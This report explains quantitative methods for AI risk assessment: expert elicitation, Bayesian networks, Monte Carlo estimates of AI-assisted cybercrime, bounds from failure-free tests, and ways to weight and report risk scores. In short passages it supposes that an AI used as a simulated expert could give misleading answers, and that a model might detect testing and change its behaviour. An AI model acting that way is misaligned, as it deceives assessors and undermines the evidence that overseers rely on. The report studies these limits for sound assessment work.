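SaferAI collects the estimates with a form of expert elicitation called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, each expert estimates again, and the organisers combine the new estimates without requiring agreement. For each value, experts give the lowest plausible figure, the highest plausible figure, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range.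 Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Each expert must give 50 sets of estimates for a scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI capability, and a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose an insurer covers many retailers that use assistants like the one in the refund example. It wants to estimate its yearly losses from criminals who use AI to steal customer records in bulk. To succeed, a criminal has to get into a retailer's systems, reach the records and take them without anyone intervening.

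A Bayesian network represents these events as a diagram, with an arrow from each event to the events that it directly affects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In this case, suppose there are two independent ways in, which work 20 and 25 percent of the time:

- If criminals can try both ways, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40 percent.
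- If they have to choose one, the chance is between 20 and 25 percent, depending on how often they choose each.
- If they can try both, 30 percent of those who get in reach the records, and half of those take them, the overall chance of success is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 6 percent.

A network can also include a cause that several steps share. Skilled criminals are more likely to succeed at every step, so the insurer could add skill as a cause of all three. SaferAI's cyber models are simpler. Each step has a probability of success, given that the previous step succeeded, which depends on how capable the AI is.

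Since nobody knows these values exactly, each factor needs a range. SaferAI uses a distribution called PERT for quantities such as attempts and losses. Its mean is

mean = (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6

SaferAI fits a related distribution to probabilities, but the insurer can use the same formula for all three factors:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 50 | 140 | 60 |
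| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Loss per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

If the factors are independent, the expected loss is 60 × 0.06 × $1.5 million, or $5.4 million a year. Multiplying the most likely values gives only $2.5 million. The expected loss is higher because each factor could be far above its most likely value but only a little below it.

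The low and high values in the formula are the outer limits of the distribution. An expert who is 90 percent confident in a range thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the value falls outside it, so the insurer can't use the ends of that range as the low and high values. SaferAI instead finds the outer limits that best fit each expert's range and confidence.

Monte Carlo sampling shows how uncertain the total is. A computer draws a random value for each factor, favouring values near the most likely one, and multiplies them. One draw might be 45 attempts, a 4 percent chance of success and a loss of $0.9 million, which gives $1.6 million a year. Another might be 80 attempts, 9 percent and $2 million, which gives $14.4 million. After many thousands of draws, the average is close to $5.4 million and about 90 percent of the results lie between $1.4 million and $13 million.

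These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. Suppose instead that criminals are either poorly or well organised, with equal probability:

| Criminals | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly organised | 40 | 3% | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Well organised | 80 | 9% | $2 million | $14.4 million |
| Average | 60 | 6% | $1.5 million | $7.8 million |

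The average of each factor is the same as before, but the expected loss is 44 percent higher because the high values occur together. SaferAI acknowledges that more attackers would probably try an attack that is more likely to succeed, and that its models leave this link out. The models do preserve the dependence between one expert's estimates. Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, those estimates stay together.

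### Estimates for AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

The risk estimates cover two levels of AI capability. The first represents the best systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. This level is out of date because AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The second is a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks.

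A language model produced most of the estimates of AI's effect. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and treated its answers as those of five experts. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

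For the ransomware scenario, the baseline without AI is 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year. As the insurer's example shows, multiplying best guesses can give a figure well below the mean. To check whether the ransom payments were plausible, the team scaled them up to all criminals of this kind and got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

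The next table shows three of the factors. The figures with AI come from 100,000 draws based on the simulated experts' answers, and the brackets show the range of the middle 90 percent of draws.

| Factor | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the victim's network | 65% | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
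| Victim's recovery cost | $0.65 million | $0.70 million ($0.28 to $1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 to $1.53 million) |

The ranges are much wider than the estimated effect of AI. The most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12 with 2025 AI, but the top of the range is about fifteen times the bottom.

The AI of 2025 increased the estimated yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical system generally increased it further. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

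In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers. But they also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean by itself. In the insurer's example, the baseline for attempts was 20, 50 and 140, with a mean of 60. If a simulated expert estimated 45, 55 and 65 with AI, the most likely value would rise from 50 to 55 while the mean fell from 60 to 55. The insurer would conclude that AI reduces attempts, even though the estimate implied that they would probably increase.

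The simulated experts' estimates also differed from those of the human experts. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues accept that their results based on simulated experts may be systematically too low.

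The human estimates had problems too. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but some did this much more consistently than others. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert apparently didn't take the baseline into account and gave a value with AI that was a third as large.

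Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the numbers can help compare risks and judge the direction of change. The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce harm are a reason to be cautious even about the direction.

### Starting from a taxonomy of hazards

SaferAI mostly starts from kinds of attack that have happened before, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system itself. As Jackson and colleagues describe the framework, the assessor works through a four-part taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor considers harms that arise because the system is good at something as well as those that arise because it is bad at something.

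The assessor then traces paths forwards from capabilities and backwards from harms. Starting from the refund assistant's power to pay refunds, the assessor reaches fraud. They also start from a harm, such as a violent former partner learning a customer's new address, and trace it back to the assistant's access to records and its weak identity checks. An assessor who began with fraud could easily miss this second path.

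The framework gives graded levels instead of precise probabilities. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood is divided into bands of odds that span orders of magnitude. To estimate likelihood, the assessor multiplies the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it. For example, probabilities of 90, 10 and 1 percent give a likelihood of 0.09 percent.

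Broad bands are reasonable when estimates are this uncertain. If each band covered a factor of ten, the insurer's figures of $5.4 million and $2.5 million would both fall between $1 million and $10 million, so the choice between them would not affect the rating. But a safeguard that halved the loss from $5.4 million to $2.7 million would not change the rating either.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls the framework's choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. An assessor could combine the two methods by using the taxonomy to look for scenarios and then making detailed estimates for the few that seem most serious.

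### Can anyone list the failures in advance?

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume people can identify the ways a system might fail. The assumption broadly holds for a reactor, which has known components and operating limits. But people can use a general-purpose AI system for tasks that its developer never considered, and its mistakes may look like correct answers.

A route that nobody lists gets a probability of zero. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for causes outside the model, but SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. If the insurer had missed a third way in that works 10 percent of the time, the chance of getting in would be 46 percent instead of 40, and the expected loss would be $6.2 million instead of $5.4 million.

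SaferAI replies that entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total over the next twelve months. It offers no data for this, and the argument becomes weaker over longer periods. Murray and colleagues concede that wholly new threats need a different approach. Even when assessors can name a new kind of attack, they have nothing to multiply if the baseline number of attackers is zero.

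A second reply is to treat the incomplete estimates as lower bounds. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026, thought that many current methods produce lower bounds. A lower bound is enough to reject a system if the risk from the known scenarios alone exceeds the acceptable level. It can't show that a system is safe enough, because the missing scenarios could push the total over the limit.

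Touzet and colleagues suggest combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, a combination they found in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. A guarantee can work without a list of everything that might go wrong. For example, the retailer's database could release only the record of the logged-in customer. Then no message, however inventive, could get the assistant to hand over other customers' records, though a flaw in the database might still expose them.

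This is the best reply because it reduces the harm from failures that nobody predicted, but it applies mainly to the ordinary software around an AI model. Touzet and colleagues say that strong guarantees about the models themselves are hard to give because current models are opaque, and call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

### How complicated a model should be

The workshop participants did not agree on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. Wisakanto and members of SaferAI helped write the workshop paper, so it isn't an independent review of their methods, but it discusses the weaknesses openly.

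Most current models assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that helps with one step of an attack, for example, will probably help with others. But a model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45, so estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes.

Participants doubted that more detail is worthwhile when data are sparse, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. Most models also describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Assessors can build these responses into a model, but they then have to estimate many more values. The alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often, but participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

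Jackson and her colleagues had earlier proposed a Bayesian network that covers the whole contest between attackers and defenders instead of single attacks. They acknowledge two limits. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent an attack that changes the defences, which then change the attack. Its probability tables can also become very large. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes.

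There was more agreement that assessors should use several models. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. For AI risk, two models might give yearly losses of $2 million and $20 million, but in both, staff approval might reduce the loss more than a filter would. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which total is right. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share an assumption, such as a leak term of zero, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

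A model's purpose also affects how much evidence it needs. A regulator setting a limit may want cautious, upper-bound estimates, while a security team deciding what to fix first can often use rough ones.

### Language models in place of experts

Good estimates require people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and such people are scarce. Workshop participants considered two substitutes: skilled general forecasters and language models. The forecasters sometimes do as well as specialists, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Language models are much cheaper and can produce thousands of estimates.

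Jackson and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. Language models have given consistent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate. Capstick and colleagues developed AutoElicit, in which a language model supplies the starting probabilities for a statistical model. They tested it on structured tasks such as medical classification, which are less ambiguous than AI risk. Selby and colleagues found that language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented situations and varied from one model to another.

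Using an AI system to estimate risk can also be circular, because the system may be similar to the one under assessment and have the same blind spots. A more capable system might detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and give misleading answers. Even if the estimates were good, policymakers might trust them less than those of human experts.

Estimates from one language model given five expert profiles are not independent. In the cyber study, the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, and a second round of estimates did not improve the simulated experts' answers.

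Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. For example, the insurer could first estimate every factor with a language model, then find which ones affect the total most and ask human experts about those. It could start with quantities such as the number of attackers, on which the simulated and human experts disagreed most.

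## Putting uncertainty into the score

The automated judge flagged no disclosures of private data in the retailer's 3,000 test conversations. The retailer still needs a figure for disclosures in its risk score. For a year with a million conversations, common methods give estimates from $0 to $2 million.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

The simplest estimate is the observed rate, which is zero. But if the assistant disclosed data in one conversation in 10,000, a test of this size would still find no disclosures 74 percent of the time, and the retailer would face 100 disclosures a year. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that an estimate of zero is inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk, and that the usual approximations for confidence intervals can fail when events are rare. When a test finds no disclosures,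 the ordinary formula for the standard error also gives zero, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the rate.

A better approach is to find how high the true rate could be before a clean test becomes implausible. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of a disclosure, the chance of none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

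(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is about one in 1,000, or 1,000 disclosures a year. For 90 percent confidence, 2.3 replaces the 3. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI systems trained by trial and error, uses the exact version of this formula. It finds that about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

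Another approach is to average over the possible rates. This requires a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. After the test, the average rate is

(failures + *a*) ÷ (tests + 2*a*)

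where *a* is 1 for the uniform prior and ½ for the Jeffreys prior.

| Method | Disclosures per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | $0 |
| Average with a Jeffreys prior | 167 | $333,000 |
| Average with a uniform prior | 333 | $666,000 |
| 95% upper bound | about 1,000 | about $2 million |

Wrong refunds cost about $225,000 a year after correction for the judge's mistakes. They are a bigger problem than disclosures if the retailer uses the observed rate, but a smaller one with any of the other three methods.

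Both priors start from an average failure rate of 50 percent, which is far too high for any assistant a retailer would consider launching. The retailer could base its prior on experience instead. Suppose an earlier assistant disclosed data 20 times in a million conversations, and the retailer gives this record the weight of 50,000 conversations with one disclosure. Adding the 3,000 clean conversations gives a rate of one in 53,000, or 19 disclosures a year, costing $38,000. Wrong refunds are then the bigger problem again. Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of Bayesian calculation for combining expert judgment with limited test results. But when a test finds no failures, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the retailer should publish the prior with the result.

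These figures assume that the test conversations are independent and representative, and that the judge detects every disclosure. If the judge detects only 80 percent of disclosures, the upper bound rises to about 1,250 a year. If the test consisted of 300 prompts with ten runs each, and each prompt either always or never causes a disclosure, the bound is about 10,000 a year, or $20 million.

More testing lowers the bound, but slowly. The retailer would need about 27,000 clean conversations to bring the bound below the $225,000 cost of wrong refunds. Showing that there will be no more than one disclosure a year would take three million, or three years of normal use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that people who certify safety have long faced this problem.

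*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) presents a theorem that, for any testing budget, there is a harm rate below which a clean result cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The harm rate depends on what the judge counts, so a stricter judge that flags borderline replies may raise it enough for the tests to be informative. For example, the retailer could count every time the assistant opens the wrong customer's record, even if the assistant reveals nothing. The retailer would then have to estimate how often such near misses become disclosures. Testing is even more limited if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, because more tests then add little information about its behaviour in real use.

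### What to report

The retailer has several ways to report these results, and each encourages a different decision.

| What the retailer reports | Figure for disclosures | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using the observed rate | $0 | It spends nothing on preventing disclosures |
| Mean over the uncertainty | $333,000 | It works on disclosures before refunds |
| Cautious upper bound | $2 million | It delays the launch or restricts access to records |
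| Interval | $0 to $2 million | It cannot rank the two risks, because the interval for refunds ($29,000 to $420,000) lies inside this one |
| Mean with a confidence grade | $333,000, weak evidence | It works on disclosures first, but knows that more tests could change the order |
| Range of probabilities with no single value | 0 to 1 in 1,000 | It looks for a safeguard that makes sense across the range |

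The mean can be higher than the most likely outcome. With the Jeffreys prior, disclosures have a higher mean cost than wrong refunds, but the chance that they cost more than $225,000 a year is only 41 percent. A small chance of a very high disclosure rate raises the mean. The mean is still the right figure for a budget, since the retailer would have to pay for large losses if they happened.

A confidence grade shows the quality of the evidence separately from the estimate. One failure in 100 tests and 100 failures in 10,000 both give a rate of 1 percent, but the 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 5.4 percent for the smaller sample and 0.8 to 1.2 percent for the larger one. Wilson and colleagues recommend grading the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak, based on the data, methods and assumptions. A careful assessment can still get a weak grade if there was little data.

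A busy manager may read the number and skip the grade. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. "A few hundred thousand dollars" would describe the retailer's estimate more fairly than "$333,222".

### Paté-Cornell's six levels

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of sophistication in treating uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) explains what each level involves and where it is useful. The right-hand column applies the levels to the refund assistant, using the Jeffreys prior for levels 3 to 5.

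| Level | Treatment | Disclosures by the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | The assistant can read customers' records |
| 1 | Worst case | It discloses the data of all 500,000 customers, at a cost of $1 billion |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | About $2 million a year |
| 3 | Best estimate or other central value | $333,000 a year |
| 4 | One distribution of outcomes | An 8 percent chance of losing more than $1 million in a year |
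| 5 | Chance and lack of knowledge kept separate | A separate distribution of yearly losses for each possible disclosure rate |

Level 0 is enough when a safeguard is easy to put in place and the decision is clear. If the assistant doesn't need customers' home addresses to process refunds, the retailer can remove its access to them without calculating anything. Abrahamsson says Level 1 is rarely useful because someone can always imagine a worse case.

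When Abrahamsson wrote, Level 2 was the most common approach in many branches of engineering, including fire safety. But two assessors may not be equally cautious, so their upper bounds are hard to compare. Ranking risks by their upper bounds can also give a different order from ranking them by their means. And caution builds up quickly when an assessor uses a high value for every factor. In the earlier example of an insurer's losses from data theft, multiplying the highest values for attempts, success and damage gives $88 million a year, although about 95 percent of the simulated results were below $13 million.

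A level 4 analysis combines all the uncertainty in one distribution, which is enough to set a budget but doesn't show whether more research would help. For level 5, the assessor can use a two-phase Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a possible disclosure rate, simulates many years at that rate, then repeats with other rates. At a rate of one in a million, 37 percent of years have no disclosures, while at one in 1,000, almost every year has between 900 and 1,100.

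For the refund assistant, uncertainty about the rate produces a standard deviation of about 236 disclosures a year, while chance variation from year to year adds only about 13. More testing would therefore be valuable. If chance variation were the larger part, the retailer would do better to buy insurance or hold money in reserve.

Paté-Cornell notes that treating uncertainty in detail can be complex and costly, so it isn't always justified. A retailer choosing between two small repairs, for example, can usually stop at level 3. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the results of a risk assessment "can't be reduced to a single number" and presents the frequency of each outcome as a distribution.

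### When a score below the threshold settles nothing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system for deployment because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example includes no interval or sample size for the score.

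Suppose the 0.18 were a failure rate, from 9 failures in 50 trials. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.31, so the true rate could be above the 0.25 threshold. With a uniform prior, the chance of that is about 15 percent. The organisation might accept that chance for a tool that sorts invoices but not for one that controls medical equipment. With 27 failures in 150 trials, the same rate, the top of the interval would fall just below 0.25.

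In a case study by Lee and colleagues, an AI system replaced one of two people who evaluate bids for government contracts. They tested it on 200 synthetic bids and found that the person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and perhaps slightly better. But a difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 bids is less than half a bid, so it is no evidence that the AI is better. The example is probably simplified, because Lee and colleagues recommend confidence intervals elsewhere in the paper.

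A more careful rule has three outcomes. The organisation accepts the system if the whole interval is below the threshold, rejects it if the whole interval is above, and runs more tests or restricts the system if the interval contains the threshold. Without a rule of this kind, comparing a risk estimate with a limit is what Abrahamsson calls "a fairly arbitrary exercise".

The organisation should decide in advance how many times it will check the results. *CORE-RL* suggests adding test runs only while the early results leave a realistic chance of passing, which saves money. But an assessor who recalculates an ordinary interval after every batch, and stops as soon as the system passes, will approve too many unsafe systems that passed by luck. Statistical methods can correct for repeated checks, but they produce wider intervals.

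### When experts disagree

Earthquake forecasters often have several models of the same fault and too few earthquakes to show which is right. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes the standard solution, called a logic tree. Each branch is a model with particular settings, and a panel of experts weights each branch by how likely it is to be correct. The forecasters usually report the weighted mean of the estimates, but sometimes a high percentile such as the 85th or 90th. The experts should agree that the final distribution represents the views of the group or of the wider scientific community, though they don't all have to believe it.

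Suppose the retailer asks five security specialists how many disclosures to expect in a year. Four say 20 and one says 1,000.

| Weight on the high estimate | Mean disclosures | Mean cost | Cost at the 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal weights) | 216 | $432,000 | $2 million |
| 10% | 118 | $236,000 | $40,000 |
| 8% | 98 | $197,000 | $40,000 |

If the retailer uses the mean, disclosures have a higher expected cost than wrong refunds when the dissenter's weight is 10 percent, and a lower one when it is 8 percent. Nobody can judge an expert's reliability that precisely. The percentile changes even more abruptly, from $40,000 to $2 million when the weight passes 15 percent.

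Zanetti objects to precise weights mainly for a similar reason. If the evidence is too thin for experts to give a precise probability of an earthquake, it is probably also too thin for them to give a precise probability that a model is correct. In practice, experts often give only verbal judgments, which someone else converts into numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

The mean also hides the disagreement, because none of the five specialists expects about 216 disclosures. Before averaging, the retailer should ask why the estimates differ. If the dissenter is thinking of organised thieves and the others of ordinary customers, they are answering different questions, and the retailer should estimate the two cases separately. If they still disagree after discussing the same case, the retailer should report both figures.

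### Ranges of probability

Zanetti proposes replacing the weights with a set of nested ranges. An expert might have low confidence that the assistant will disclose data 10 to 30 times a year, medium confidence in a range of 5 to 200, and high confidence in 0 to 1,000. Higher-stakes decisions require more confidence, so they have to take a wider range into account. The retailer could use the narrowest range to choose which of two minor faults to fix first, and the widest to decide whether to give the assistant access to customers' bank details.

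The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly separates probability from confidence. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent, while a different scale, from very low to very high, expresses confidence in the finding. Its guidance says not to interpret confidence as a probability.

This approach reflects weak evidence better than a precise weight does, but someone still has to decide how much confidence each decision needs. If the widest range is very wide, it might be impossible for any system to pass a high-stakes test.

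A range can also include uncertainty about what counts as harm, which an ordinary interval leaves out. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed tests of a language model that ranked the résumés of equally qualified Black and white men. Under the 80 percent threshold for hiring discussed earlier, harm occurred in 55 percent of cases, with a 95 percent interval of 54 to 57 percent. Under another common threshold, 67 percent, it occurred in 21 percent of cases. More data would narrow each interval but would not show which threshold is right. The researchers suggest reporting that the chance of harm is between about 20 and 57 percent.

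Sometimes even a range is hard to justify. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025), in a chapter of *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, use the term "severe uncertainty" for cases where nobody can give a meaningful probability. Their main example is general-purpose AI. They argue that it is easy to foresee someone tricking such a system into writing malicious software, but unclear how anyone could estimate the probability of this before the system is in wide use.

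The retailer may be able to decide without a probability. Suppose that restricting the database to the logged-in customer's record, as suggested earlier, costs $10,000 a year and prevents almost all disclosures. At $2,000 per disclosure, the safeguard saves money if it prevents more than five a year. The four specialists who expect 20 disclosures and the one who expects 1,000 would all support it.

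### Should ignorance raise the score?

If the retailer uses an upper bound as its score, a lightly tested system gets a worse score than a heavily tested one, even if neither has ever failed. The table shows the estimated yearly cost of disclosures after different numbers of clean tests.

| Clean tests | Observed rate | Mean with a Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0 | $32 million | $190 million |
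| 300 | $0 | $3.3 million | $20 million |
| 3,000 | $0 | $333,000 | $2 million |
| 30,000 | $0 | $33,000 | $200,000 |

Caution is one reason to raise a system's risk score when its risks are uncertain. If a mistake could seriously hurt people, the company that wants to launch the system should have to show that it is safe.

Incentives are probably a stronger reason. If a company can report the observed rate, it does best by testing as little as possible. A system that discloses data in 1 percent of conversations would cause 10,000 disclosures a year, but it has a 74 percent chance of getting a perfect score on 30 tests and almost no chance of getting one on 3,000. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives this as an example of "risk hacking". With an upper bound, each additional clean test improves the score, so a company with a safe system has a reason to keep testing.

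The main argument against raising the score is that it mixes the likely harm with the lack of evidence. A score of $2 million could mean that the assistant discloses data 1,000 times a year or that nobody has tested it enough. The retailer should repair the assistant in the first case and test it in the second. A security team that ranks its work by upper bounds may spend months repairing systems that don't need repair.

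Raising the score also penalises new systems. Suppose the retailer's old assistant is known to disclose data 400 times a year, at a cost of $800,000. The new one has passed 3,000 tests, so the upper bound on its annual cost is $2 million. If the retailer compares these figures, it will keep the old assistant. But with the Jeffreys prior, there is an 88 percent chance that the new one discloses data less often than the old one.

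Upper bounds also can't simply be added. Suppose the retailer runs a separate test of 3,000 conversations for each of ten kinds of disclosure and finds none. Each kind has an upper bound of 1,000 disclosures a year, and the ten bounds add up to 10,000. But if the true total were that high, the chance of ten clean tests would be less than one in a trillion. The 95 percent upper bound for all ten kinds together is only about 1,000.

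The best compromise is to let uncertainty affect permission to launch more than it affects the estimate of harm. The retailer can use the mean, with a published prior, to set budgets and rank repairs. It can then require the upper bound to be below a separate limit before launch, with a stricter limit for more severe harms. Requiring a minimum number of tests would remove most of the incentive to test less. Gasiola and colleagues similarly recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. They say a regulator could choose a lower bound if its priority were to avoid unnecessary rules.

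Rubrics also need a rule for scoring missing answers. AIVSS uses high default values, while Canada's questionnaire uses low ones. High defaults are usually better, because a company with good evidence will then provide it, and a company that doesn't answer may have something to hide. But if most answers are missing, high defaults push every system towards the top of the scale, and the scores no longer help people choose between systems.

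Assessors can reduce this problem by marking every default and reporting the score for both the lowest and highest plausible answers. If the system is in the same severity band either way, the missing answer doesn't matter. If the band changes, that answer is the one to look for first. Once assessors have data on enough similar systems, they can replace the worst possible value with a high but realistic one, such as the level that only a tenth of those systems exceed.

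## Using one score across different applications

The language model behind the refund assistant could also run a clinic's triage aid, which asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how soon to see a doctor. A company that sells the model for both uses would like to publish one risk score, but most of the score's inputs differ between the two.

| | Refund assistant | Triage aid |
|---|---|---|
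| Users | Shoppers, a few of them dishonest | Patients, some of them confused or in pain |
| Tools | Payments and customer records | Appointments and medical records |
| A serious mistake | Disclosing a customer's address | Telling someone with a heart attack to wait |
| Chance of correction | The retailer can ask for a wrong refund back | A nurse has to notice in time |

Suppose a model misunderstands people in 0.5 percent of conversations at both a retailer and a clinic. The retailer has a million conversations a year, so if each of the 5,000 misunderstandings led to a wrong $40 refund, it would lose $200,000. The clinic has 20,000 conversations a year, so it has 100 misunderstandings. If ten of those make an urgent case look routine, and a nurse who reviews the advice catches eight, two patients a year wait too long. Without the nurse, ten do. The model's failure rate is 0.5 percent either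 way, so the clinic can't use it to decide whether it needs the nurse.

### Comparable scores and scores that fit the use

Piorkowski and colleagues want a metric to apply to different types of model, so that a buyer can compare, say, a decision tree with a neural network. They also want a summary score to give more weight to whatever matters most in a particular use. For example, fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and outside attacks are less of a concern for a model behind a company's firewall. But once two assessors have dropped or reweighted different metrics, their totals no longer measure the same thing. Piorkowski and colleagues leave open how to keep such totals comparable.

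There are four main designs, and each gives up something.

| Design | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One general score | Anyone can compare any two systems | It ignores the use |
| General score with context weights | One number that fits the use | Someone has to choose the weights, and totals with different weights aren't comparable |
| Profile of separate scores | Strengths and weaknesses stay visible | There is often no overall winner |
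| Separate scale for each field | Units and thresholds suit the field | Nobody can compare systems across fields |

A general score can also hide the one weakness that matters to a buyer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that a localised failure can severely limit an agent's usefulness in practice even as its overall benchmark scores rise.

Separate scales are normal in engineering. Aviation has a limit of one failure per billion flight hours, while He and colleagues cite a limit of one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. A robot that handles 600 items an hour can fail about every 17 hours and stay within its limit. This higher failure rate is acceptable because a dropped parcel does much less harm than a plane crash, but someone choosing where to spend a safety budget can't decide by comparing the two limits.

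Another option is to keep one general score and set a different threshold for each application. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a business may accept a less accurate fraud detector if fraud costs it little. Similarly, the clinic could require a lower risk score than the retailer does. This keeps scores comparable, but a stricter threshold rejects more systems without changing their order, so the approach works only if the same system would be the better choice in both places.

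### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose very large tests have measured how often three systems disclose private data and how often they give physically dangerous advice. For the retailer, dangerous advice might be telling a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The retailer puts 70 percent of the weight on privacy and 30 percent on physical safety, and the clinic does the reverse. A lower weighted total is better.

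| System | Disclosures per 100,000 conversations | Dangerous advice per 100,000 | Retailer's total | Clinic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The retailer should choose A and the clinic should choose B. A single published ranking would mislead one of them.

The buyer doesn't always need exact weights. A and B have equal totals when privacy has 40 percent of the weight, since 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 both come to 4.4. If the clinic's staff disagree about whether physical safety deserves 65 or 90 percent, they don't need to settle it, because B is the better choice either way.

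C is worse than both A and B on both measures, so it ranks below them under any weights. Decision theorists call this dominance, and when it holds, the profile is enough to compare the systems. Unlike a weighted total, dominance also works with ordinal scores, because renumbering the levels doesn't change which system is better on each measure.

The drawback is that dominance becomes less common as the profile gets longer. If an independent coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each measure, one would dominate the other half the time with two measures but only one time in 16 with five, the number of risk dimensions Piorkowski and colleagues list. Real scores tend to be correlated, so dominance is probably more common than that.

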